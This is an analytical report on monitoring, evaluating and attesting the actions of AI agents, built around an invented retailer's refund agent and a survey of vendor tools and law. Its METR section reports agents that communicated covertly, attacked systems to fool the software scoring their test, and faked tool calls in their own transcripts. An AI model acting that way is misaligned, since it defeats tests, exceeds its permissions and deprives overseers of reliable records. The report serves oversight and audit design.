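Here *c* is the chance that someone breaks the signatures or hashes, which is negligible with sound cryptography. The other terms are the chances that an action goes unrecorded (*m*), that the run depends on an undeclared input (*u*) and that the log's clock runs out of order (*t*). These three depend on how well the operator runs the system, and the paper gives no values for them. If *m* were 0.1%, the proof could not guarantee a failure chance below 0.1%, however strong the signatures. The proof is useful mainly for identifying the operational failures an auditor should look for.

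Rhodes and Kang, unlike Salfeld-Nebgen, report test results. Their prototype ran on a single computer and added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run. That was 66% of the 4.1 milliseconds that a very simple task took, but only 4.4% of the time for a batch of 50 parallel tasks. The delay is tiny compared with the seconds a language model often takes to approve an action. However, the test policy was fairly simple, and a longer one would take more time. A typical record of eight events took up 1.1 kilobytes after compression, but the saved inputs could make it 10 to 100 times larger.

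Rhodes and Kang also tried two kinds of attack, 10,000 times each. In one, an action skipped the approval step, and in the other, someone altered, reordered or deleted events. The validator rejected every attacked record and no genuine one. They say this confirms that the mechanism works but not that it is secure, since deleting an event necessarily breaks the chain. The tests didn't include the more worrying cases of a stolen key or an action missing from the record.

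A certificate also doesn't show that the contract was sensible. The $480 refund complied with policy version 7, so it would pass all five checks. Salfeld-Nebgen's model could have stopped the refund only if the retailer had listed the return date as required evidence and included the 30-day limit in the policy. The retailer could combine the two designs by saving the warehouse's signed statement among the replay inputs. An auditor who replayed the decision would then see the return date it depended on and who had vouched for that date.

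## Combining the three functions in one platform

A governance platform connects an agent's rules, monitors, judges and records so that a finding in one part can change another. In the invented example, the judge detected the late refund, but the pre-action check stayed the same, so the agent could repeat the mistake the next morning. A platform can use the judge's finding to update the check, but it can also give all its parts the same weaknesses.

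### The $480 refund from registration to a new rule

Before the invented refund agent makes its first call, the retailer registers it with an owner, a version, a list of tools and its own credential. A register is useful only if it also includes agents that nobody declared. Microsoft (2026) describes features in its commercial agent-management product, Agent 365, that look for agents staff have installed on Windows devices and import lists of agents from Amazon's and Google's clouds. Some of these features were still in preview when the product launched in May.

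The register should also record the agent configuration that the retailer approved. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes an open-source governance tool that hashes 18 fields of an agent's configuration, including its instructions, tools and model. If someone edits one line of the instructions after approval, the hash changes and the tool prompts a review. The tool does not detect when a provider changes a model's behaviour but keeps its name.

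The retailer then loads policy version 7, whose $500 limit allows the $480 refund. The platform records the request, the decision, the policy version, the return date and the payment provider's confirmation.

Suppose that, to save money, the retailer's judge scores a random 100 of the day's 1,000 refund decisions. The $480 refund has a 10% chance of being scored, but a repeated fault is more likely to be caught. If the agent refunded 20 late returns that day and the judge catches 60% of the wrong decisions it scores, the judge has about a 71% chance of flagging at least one of them.

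In this case the judge marks the $480 refund as wrong. The platform signs the verdict along with the versions of the judge, the rubric and the policy, and adds it to the tamper-evident log beside the original receipt. An outsider can later see that the rules allowed the payment and that the retailer found the mistake the same night.

An expert confirms the verdict, and the retailer drafts policy version 8, which sends any refund after day 30 to a person because a faulty item may still qualify. The order system must now supply the purchase and return dates to the check. Before activating the rule, the retailer runs it on September's records to see how many refunds it would have held. If it would have held 50 a day, reviewing them at six minutes each would take five hours a day, so the retailer might need another reviewer. The September refund stays in the log under version 7 after version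 8 takes effect.

The table shows what each function contributes and what it cannot detect.

| | Monitoring | Evaluation | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Tool call, policy and selected facts, or the whole trajectory in a later review | Trajectory, outcome, rubric and the policy then in force | Log entries, decisions, version numbers and outside confirmations |
| Timing | Before the action or soon after it | Before release, then on samples of live work | When the platform writes each entry and publishes each root |
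| Output | Permission, refusal, referral or alert | Verdicts and an estimated error rate | Signed receipts, proofs and timestamps |
| Main users | On-call staff and reviewers | Developers and the owner of the returns policy | Customers, banks, auditors and courts |
| Blind spot | Facts it doesn't receive, such as the return date | Decisions outside the sample, and harm that has already happened | False or missing entries, and bad decisions that the rules allowed |

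### How one function improves another

In version 8, evaluation supplied a rule that the monitor lacked, and reviewed alerts can supply test cases for evaluation. In an article published by IBM, *Effective governance frameworks for AI agents*, Prasad recommends a cycle in which a team tests an agent, releases it, watches it in live use and adds its failures to the test set. False alarms belong in the test set too. If the retailer's monitor wrongly held a refund for a faulty item, a test that expects payment would show whether the next policy repeats the error.

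The test set also needs cases from the retailer's random sample, since one built only from alerts would flatter the monitor.

Refusals can also reveal gaps in the policy. Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses any type of action that nobody has defined and shows the attempt to the operator. If the refund agent tried to issue store credit, the retailer's staff would see the attempt and could define the action with a limit. The system keeps one row for each type of action because an agent may retry a refused action often enough to fill a table of attempts. It stores the names of the action's parameters but not their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are sensitive.

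Attestation makes results comparable over time by recording which rules and which judge applied. Oswal and Cadeddu never alter an old definition of an action, and each record points to the version that governed it. Judges need recorded versions too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers ready-made judges whose settings customers can't change, but it says it will keep improving them. If the refund agent's score rose from 86% to 90% after such an improvement, the cause could be a change in the agent or in the judge. Having the judge score the same labelled refunds every week would help the retailer tell which.

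Automatic feedback is riskier. After a serious incident, KYA can propose giving more weight to the risk factors involved, but an operator must approve the change. According to the software's documentation, one false alarm could otherwise silently weaken the rules. Customers can make KYA's risk weights stricter than the default but not more lenient. This limits the harm from a forged or careless update but doesn't help a customer whose default is too strict. The invented retailer must be able to relax a rule, for instance if a new law gives customers longer to return goods.

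Feedback also makes the monitor and the judge more alike. Under version 8, both compare the same two dates from the same order system, so a time-zone fault that shifted those dates would cause errors in both.

### When a second check adds little

Suppose the retailer's monitor misses 17% of bad actions, as Claude Code's auto mode did in Anthropic's test, and its judge misses 40%. If their errors are independent, the judge also misses 40% of what the monitor missed, so 6.8% of bad actions (0.17 × 0.40) get past both. If the judge misses everything the monitor missed, 17% get past both, and adding the judge doesn't improve detection.

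The table applies this to 20 bad actions a day over a 30-day month, and assumes that the judge scores every action.

| Share of the monitor's misses that the judge also misses | Share of bad actions both miss | Undetected in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (independent errors) | 6.8% | 41 of 600 |
| 70% | 11.9% | 71 of 600 |
| 100% (complete overlap) | 17% | 102 of 600 |

Testing the monitor and the judge separately would not show which row applies, because the judge could miss 40% of all bad actions in every row. With complete overlap, for example, it would miss the 17 in every 100 bad actions that the monitor missed, plus 23 of the other 83.

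The retailer has to run the monitor and the judge on the same labelled cases and count the bad actions that both miss. Suppose that out of 100 bad actions, the monitor missed 17 and the judge missed 7 of those 17. The estimated overlap would be 41%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 64%. The retailer could then rule out complete overlap but could not conclude that the errors were independent.

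### Separate models, administrators and keys

Giving the monitor and the judge different inputs may help more than building them on different models, because two different models that receive the same incomplete facts will often make the same mistake. The retailer's monitor could use the order system's dates, its judge could read the warehouse's own report, and a code check could compare payments with the provider's list. The usual advice is to use different models, preferably from different developers. Mohammadi's three-vote judge offers some support for this, since it gained almost nothing from asking the same model again.

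Oswal and Cadeddu object to placing a check inside the agent's own program, because the check then shares "a failure domain" with the agent, and the same team changes both under the same deadlines. The same argument applies to the administrators who control the checks. If the returns manager could raise the $500 limit, delete a question from the judge's rubric and close alerts, one person under pressure to speed up refunds could weaken all three functions.

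The retailer could let the returns manager propose a policy change, require the finance department to approve it and put the security team in charge of the log. A business too small for three administrators could require two people to approve each change and automatically notify someone outside the team.

Signing keys need a similar division. If the agent's requests, the check's decisions and the judge's verdicts are each signed with a different key, someone who steals the agent's key can forge a request but not an approval. As with AgentBound's two signatures, this adds little protection if one administrator controls all the keys.

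A platform also has its own agents, such as an AI judge that reads customers' conversations. Oswal and Cadeddu report that their product's internal agents are subject to the same identity checks and approvals as customers' agents and are recorded in the same log. A separate set of rules stops a customer's policy from accidentally authorising an internal action. They acknowledge that a flawed control remains flawed when a vendor applies it to itself, so this practice is better evidence that the vendor doesn't exempt its own agents than that its controls work.

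Functions that fail in different ways should also run separately. A payment should wait for the pre-action check, but not for the judge that scores it that night. If the retailer's platform ran the check and the judge as one service, a fault in the judge could stop every refund.

### What the vendors document

Microsoft's security overview of Agent 365 describes managed identities for agents, real-time blocking of malicious tool calls, and audit records that staff can search, preserve and export. It doesn't describe any scoring of agents' decisions or any record that an outsider could verify without trusting the customer.

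The other product, the Agent Governance Toolkit, is free and open source. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*, the toolkit checks every action against a policy before the action runs and gives agents a trust score from 0 to 1,000. The score summarises how an agent has behaved, so it can't replace a verdict on a particular refund.

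Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* is unusually useful to a buyer because it lists what the toolkit doesn't do:

- It doesn't connect actions that are harmless separately but harmful together. An agent with permission to read a customer database and to post messages could publish the customer list.
- Its log records what the agent attempted and whether the policy allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded.
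- If nobody has loaded a policy, it allows everything, while the dashboard may still show "governed".

The last of these could easily happen to the invented retailer if version 8 failed to load. Microsoft recommends a strict mode that blocks any action that isn't explicitly permitted. The retailer could also submit a $501 refund on a dummy order every morning and confirm that the check blocks automatic payment.

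Attestation is the toolkit's strongest documented function. Microsoft's *Merkle Chain for Audit Tamper Evidence* requires that people can verify the log offline, without access to the original system, and Microsoft's *Audit and compliance* shows how to get the root and publish it for outside auditors. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* adds a record that reconstructs the inputs, context and outputs of each decision. For the $480 refund, such a record could show that the check had never received the return date.

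A buyer should ask which kind of compliance report it will get. Microsoft's *Compliance verification* describes a basic mode, which confirms that the controls are installed, and an evidence mode, which examines data from a live system and produces signed records. An installed control with no policy could pass the basic mode. The three functions may also not be independent of one another. A May blog post by Microsoft (2026) describes the policy check, the detector of rogue behaviour and the audit log as running "in the same process". An agent that took over that process might interfere with all three, although it couldn't change a root that an outsider already held.

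Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, checks tool calls outside the agent. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that applies fixed rules to each call, using the user's identity and the call's arguments. The invented retailer could express both the $500 limit and the 30-day rule this way if the call included the dates and the agent could not bypass the gateway. Staff can write a rule in plain English, and the service turns it into formal code and checks it for conditions that can never be true or that permit too much. The service can't determine whether the retailer meant 30 days from purchase or from delivery.

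AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) says that security and compliance teams can set these rules without changing the agent's code, which makes separate administrators practical. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) reports that, since June, the rules can also use content filter results.

AWS also documents evaluation in more detail than Microsoft. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026) lists 13 ready-made evaluators, sampling of live traces, tests before release and custom checks that use a model or code. These would probably cover the retailer's whole rubric. But the service scores traces collected with OpenTelemetry and a related tool, according to AWS's *Evaluate agent performance with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations*. Because OpenTelemetry's default settings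 can leave out the results of tool calls, the judge might never receive the return date.

For attestation, AWS's policy documentation describes detailed logs of every decision but doesn't mention signatures or proofs for outsiders. Other AWS services may provide them, so a buyer should ask how an outside party such as a bank could verify an exported log.

IBM emphasizes evaluation and compliance. Prasad recommends judging both an agent's steps and its final answer, and says that version 2.2.0 of watsonx.governance includes risk questionnaires, a tool for comparing AI systems side by side, and sets of policies matched to laws and standards such as the EU's AI Act. Prasad's article is too general to show whether the product can refuse a tool call or sign a record.

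| Product | Check before an action | Scoring of decisions | Evidence an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Blocks malicious tool calls | Not described in the security overview | Not described in the security overview |
| Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit | Applies policies inside the agent's process | Trust scores, but no verdict on whether a permitted action was right | Hash-linked log, publishable root and signed records |
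| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Applies policies at a gateway | Ready-made and custom judges, and code checks | Logs, with no signatures described in the policy documentation |
| IBM watsonx.governance | Ask IBM | Compares systems on chosen measures | Ask IBM |

A buyer could ask compliance vendors such as OneTrust and Drata the same three questions. A list of agents or a dashboard of controls would not be enough to answer any of them.

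Vendor documentation is also no substitute for testing. Microsoft says its policy engine reaches a decision in less than 0.1 milliseconds, but its list of limitations gives no false positive or false negative rate. AWS's announcement gives no error rates for its 13 evaluators either, so the retailer would have to measure them itself.

### A comparison by an interested author

Prakash's *I tested 4 AI agent-governance tools against an open spec* compared products in May 2026 by how well their records could prove what an agent had done. Prakash wrote the specification, the 40 test scenarios and the adapters that translated each product's records into the required format. The reference implementation, from Prakash's own project, passed all 40 scenarios.

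Of the products described above, the test included only Microsoft's toolkit. It passed 17 scenarios and partly passed 5. One was covered only in its documentation, 15 were not covered and 2 did not apply. LangSmith, a tool for tracing AI applications, passed 15, Anthropic's permission system passed 12 and Cloudflare's human-approval feature passed 5.

These numbers mostly measure how closely each product resembles Prakash's format. Prakash says the table is not a ranking and that the toolkit's 15 gaps reflect deliberate choices about its scope. Prakash also considers the toolkit's log structurally stronger than the reference design, which the 40-to-17 comparison does not reflect.

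The comparison is more useful as a list of questions, such as whether one record links the exact arguments, the policy version, the approval and the result. Even a format designed to do this can fail in use. When someone approved a waiting action, Prakash's own production agent overwrote the earlier receipt and broke the link between that receipt and later ones.

### Whether a platform's log is evidence

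Quadri, who works for KYA's maker, Veldt Labs, rightly argues that the logs of tracing tools such as LangSmith and Langfuse are "operator-internal audit". The operator can use them to see who changed a setting or ran a test, but they don't give an outsider a verifiable record tied to a particular agent.

The argument is less convincing as a reason to replace those tools. Quadri says observability platforms are not meant to produce such evidence, but the hypothetical retailer could export the platforms' entries to a separate tamper-evident log, and KYA itself accepts data from them.

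KYA's first version doesn't meet the standard either. It protects its log with HMAC, a hash that, unlike a digital signature, uses the same secret key to create and check entries. The retailer's bank would need that key to verify the log, but anyone with the key could also forge entries. Quadri acknowledges that the log is "operator-verifiable" for now and leaves verification by several parties to future work.

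The paper assumes a trustworthy operator who holds the key, but its worked example claims that not even the operator can rewrite the record. An operator with the key and control of the database could rewrite it. The retailer could reduce this risk by sending the last hash of each chain to its bank. It would also need to give the bank a list of runs, because KYA keeps a separate chain for each run, and deleting a whole chain would leave the others intact.

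In Quadri's tests, KYA detected 1,068 of 1,200 artificial attacks (89%), but this total combines attacks it blocked with attacks it only logged and allowed to continue.

### The five primitives and evaluation

Oswal and Cadeddu list five functions (discovery, identity, governance, attestation and supply chain) and argue that none can be replaced by the other four. Identity checks, approvals and receipts can't detect an agent that never asks for permission, so the operator needs discovery to find it. Proof of an agent's identity doesn't determine what it may do, so governance is also needed. Attestation is needed because a service that approves actions can't be the only source of evidence about its own approvals. All four could work perfectly on an agent after someone had tampered with the description of one of its tools, so the supply chain needs its own checks.

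Of the five primitives, "governance" is the pre-action check, and "attestation" largely matches the signed record in the refund example. Discovery, identity and supply chain cover what the retailer does at registration and whenever a component changes. Monitoring, evaluation and attestation all depend on that work, so the five primitives usefully correct any platform that starts with the agent's first tool call.

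Oswal and Cadeddu's list leaves out evaluation, which passes their own test for inclusion because none of the five items on it could have revealed the $480 mistake. They don't claim that the list is complete, and they might answer that their subject is an agent's authority rather than the quality of its work. But the retailer learned through evaluation that its policy gave the agent more authority than intended.

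Their product also has gaps in the functions they do list. It records undefined actions that agents attempt, but its code for finding undeclared agents is a library that nothing runs. Its supply-chain analysis is a separate tool and doesn't yet affect approvals.

They also accept that some operators don't need this architecture. They consider checks inside the agent's own program simpler and sufficient if the agent has a small, fixed set of actions, works within one organisation and will never have to satisfy an outsider. The refund agent meets the first condition but not the other two, because it deals with a payment provider and customers may dispute its decisions.

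### The Australian government's control tower

The Australian Government's addendum on agents to its AI technical standard requires agencies to continuously monitor individual agents and their interactions. It also recommends that they establish a "control tower", a central layer that shows business, system and governance teams which agents are running, along with their risks, costs and compliance.

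The control tower may trace errors, recommend or automate responses to incidents, keep audit trails and report on compliance. It may also check whether each agent uses the best model for performance, cost and output quality. The criterion covers monitoring and internal records well, but covers evaluation only in part, through the choice of model. It doesn't require that outsiders be able to verify the records, or that different people control the rules and the log. Agencies must still follow the main standard, so the government may have such requirements elsewhere.

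Central control helps an agency with dozens of AI agents because staff can find an agent's owner and stop the agent from one place. But it also concentrates power, and misconduct would be easier to hide if one administrator could change an agent's permissions, silence its alerts and edit its audit trail.

The addendum also suggests dividing monitoring duties so that they don't overlap. This makes it clear who must respond to an alert, but an agency that also eliminated overlap between checks would lose the benefit of a second check. It would be better to give each alert a single owner while allowing two checks with different inputs on the same high-risk action.

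## Giving outsiders evidence that oversight worked

A dashboard shows operators what they have chosen to measure. Suppose the example retailer's dashboard reports that 99.6% of last quarter's refunds complied with policy version 7. An outsider can't tell from this which refunds the retailer counted, whether version 7 was a sensible policy, or whether anyone checked the figure.

An outsider first needs a defined scope that states which agent versions, accounts, dates and questions the review covers. A review of version 3.2 in September is weak evidence about version 3.3 in October. The records within that scope have to be complete, and the outsider needs a way to confirm this without relying on the operator. Test results should include the error rates of the monitor and the judge, along with the cases they got wrong.

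A reviewer with access to staff and systems can ask why someone closed an alert, or submit a $501 refund on a dummy order and see what happens. An independent reviewer chooses the samples, can publish unwelcome findings and doesn't depend on the operator for the next contract.

Different outsiders need different amounts of evidence. A customer disputing one refund mainly needs the record of that decision and the rule behind it. A regulator needs to know whether the same mistake affected thousands of people.

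### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. The invented refund agent would probably fall outside both groups, but an agent that decided which of the retailer's customers could buy on credit would probably be high-risk.

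Under the Act, a system's provider is whoever develops it or puts their own name on it, and its deployer is whoever uses it. A retailer that built and used its own credit agent would be both.

| Function | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime (Article 12) | Use the system according to its instructions (Article 26) |
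| Retention | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 19) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26) |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it (Article 14) | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it (Article 26) |
| Monitoring after release | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime (Article 72) | Monitor its operation and tell the provider about risks (Article 26) |

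Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. The July regulation that postponed them, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed the dates but not the wording of these four articles. It also exempts most systems already in use on the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launched a hiring agent in November 2027 might therefore avoid the duties until it significantly redesigned the agent. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not redesigned.

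The start date of Article 72 is less clear. The July regulation postpones only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists Article 72 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to some AI systems in regulated products. But the postponed sections define "high-risk" and contain the requirements that Article 72 monitoring is meant to check, so a provider may have little to check against until those sections apply. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

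Of these duties, the one in Article 72 is closest to what this report calls evaluation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, the provider's data must allow it to evaluate whether the system still complies. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could include sub-agents that the system calls.

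Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* requires logging but does not require hashes, signatures or tamper-evident logs. The log must record events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after release and monitor its operation. Only certain biometric identification systems must record a minimum set of fields, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. A provider of a credit agent could therefore meet the wording of Article 12 with an ordinary database that its own staff could edit.

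Technical standards may add detail. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites the late preparation of standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. A standard could recommend signed logs, and a provider that followed an officially recognised standard would be presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. That would encourage providers to sign their logs without changing Article 12.

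What a log should contain is also debatable. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests that logging each request to a model can help engineers find inputs that cause bad behaviour and notice gradual changes in performance. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For example, a log could show that a clerk approved a loan but omit that the clerk never saw the applicant's income. This is the paper's reading of the law, not a regulator's ruling, but recording what the approver saw would help any later investigation.

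The Act gives authorities powers to inspect rather than requiring proofs that anyone can check. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, along with AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter premises, copy records and question staff. The AI Office can also order access to a system, appoint independent auditors and require the company to preserve data. It can compel cooperation with daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. These powers let officials look beyond the records the company selected. Customers and business partners have no such powers, so they still depend on the operator or the authority.

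### Who has to accept an audit

In the United States, the audit rules apply mainly to companies that develop the most powerful models. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the Illinois law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its main duties on developers of such models with annual revenues above $500 million. The law would not cover the invented retailer merely because its agent used one of these models.

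Illinois law requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and assesses the internal controls meant to ensure compliance. The law also includes rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

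The law requires a developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, so an auditor could truthfully report that the developer followed a weak one, just as the $480 refund complied with policy version 7. Readers need to examine the framework as well as the audit result.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the law also requires unredacted information to be kept for five years, so an investigator may be able to see what a published version left out. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. An injured person can't sue under it and would need another legal basis to demand the records.

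California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of people and firms that audit AI systems. A registry can help a buyer identify an auditor, but registration does not prove that a particular audit was thorough. A company that plans to hire an auditor should check whether registration is already compulsory.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers only the six companies that signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Its value to outsiders will depend on what the companies let their auditors examine and publish.

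### AIUC-1, an audit standard for agents

None of these measures requires an audit, but the hypothetical retailer could choose to have one. AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also offers insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

An accredited audit firm, such as Schellman, reviews the company's policies and controls. Testers also try to provoke failures, such as leaked data, invented facts or improper tool calls. Under the scheme, a certificate lasts a year, but the technical tests take place at least every three months. Frequent testing suits agents because their error rates can change with each new version.

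The certificate would not necessarily show that the refund agent applies the 30-day rule correctly, since a general security test might never include a return on day 47. The retailer's bank should therefore ask which version the testers examined, how many cases they ran, how many failed and whether the retailer changed anything afterwards. The link with insurance gives the insurer a reason to test strictly, because it loses money when an insured agent fails. But a standard that few companies can pass would attract fewer customers.

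### METR's review of the Hugging Face incident

Outside evaluation can also follow a failure. After the July intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI invited outsiders to study what its agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and questioned nine researchers in some depth. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

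OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from an unauthorised message board that the agents had used. Many entries were fragments of files, and METR pieced them together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

The records showed that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated through the board. About 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the software that scored their test worked so that they could fool it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

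METR also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained faked tool calls. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed the output "SPOOFTEST". The cases METR found were small tests, and it could not rule out subtler ones. Auditors therefore have a strong reason to compare transcripts with records from a system that the agent can't control.

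The reviewers' check for missing transcripts changed the investigation by showing that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts METR had. By the second visit, OpenAI had provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR picked 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. It could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to a transcript. OpenAI later found transcripts for three more, and its own larger check traced about 25% of messages.

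OpenAI then ran a broader search and supplied most of the missing transcripts. METR sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 of them to the exact actions that wrote them. It identified the likely agent for six more and could not trace the last one. METR concluded that agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because 99 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true share as low as about 94.5%. Some transcripts also had gaps, so METR estimated that its transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity.

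This is good evidence about what the agents did, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's oversight worked. The agreed questions excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its response and its planned remedies. They also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims.

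METR could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and it could request data from OpenAI but not search its systems directly. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the attacking agents had used the same model. One analysis agent did not make clear that a disguised attack on Hugging Face's code was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies from its analysis agents but was not confident that it would have detected any.

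The review was only partly independent. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it allowed at most 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. In return, METR could state whether OpenAI had made any important removals that were not noted in the report, and it said there were none. METR also admitted that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this had affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

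A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms and wanted access and editorial control like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR has also called for more access than it received. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a thorough investigation would let outsiders run the models involved and search the training data for similar behaviour.

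The criticism of the terms is fair, since a company that grants access voluntarily can also withhold it. But OpenAI's cooperation helped here. The company twice invited the reviewers back and provided the transcripts that corrected their incomplete understanding, and METR published its report about six weeks after the attack ended. A legal right to the same records would protect future investigators if a company were less willing to share them.

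### Tracing 50 refunds back to the log

METR tested its transcripts by starting with messages on the board and looking for the agents that had sent them. An auditor of the invented refund agent can work in the same direction, starting with money that reached customers:

1. The auditor gets a list of September's refunds directly from the payment provider. It covers all the retailer's accounts and keys, in case the agent found another route.
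2. The auditor removes refunds that the clerks' own records account for. The rest should belong to the agent.
3. The retailer hands over the agent's log for September. Only then does the auditor draw 50 refunds at random and reveal which ones they are.
4. For each refund, the auditor uses the provider's reference to find the log entry, then compares the order, amount and time. The auditor also checks the entry against a root that the bank already holds.
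5. The auditor follows the entry to the policy version, the pre-action check's decision and any human approval. The warehouse's own records supply the return date.

Suppose the audit produces these results:

| Finding | Refunds | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The entry, decision and outside records agree, and the refund was right | 46 | None |
| The log has no entry | 1 | Find out which key and software made the payment |
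| The entry records human approval but no approver | 1 | Ask the staff on duty and inspect the approval system |
| The record is complete, but the agent refunded a late return under version 7 | 2 | Check whether version 8 would have stopped it |

The auditor could find the unlogged refund because the sample came from the payment provider's list, where that refund had the same chance of selection as any other. If the auditor had selected 50 entries from the log instead, every one could have led to a genuine payment. Even checking the whole log would not have revealed the refund, because it had no entry there.

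Starting with the log instead can reveal an entry for a payment that never reached the customer, which the provider's list can't show. Financial auditors check in both directions for the same reason. They often call the check from an outside document to the accounts "tracing" and the reverse "vouching".

A sample of 50 is too small to show that omissions are rare. In the earlier invented example, three of 640 refunds were missing from the log. If the same proportion were missing throughout September, a random sample of 50 would have only about a 21% chance of including a missing refund. An auditor who found no omissions in that sample could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that no more than about 6% of refunds were missing. The auditor would need to check 299 refunds and find no omissions to lower that limit to 1%.

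The auditor can avoid this problem by repeating the retailer's nightly comparison for the whole month, using a list that the retailer never handled. The 50 refunds are then more useful for checks that need a person, such as asking an approver what was on the screen.

The provider's list covers only money that moved, so it leaves out customers whom the agent wrongly refused. To find them, the auditor could select 50 parcels from the warehouse's list of returned goods and trace each one to a decision. If the agent can issue store credit, the auditor would also need a list from the system that holds customers' balances. To check whether the agent read customers' files without a reason, the auditor would start with the customer database's access records.
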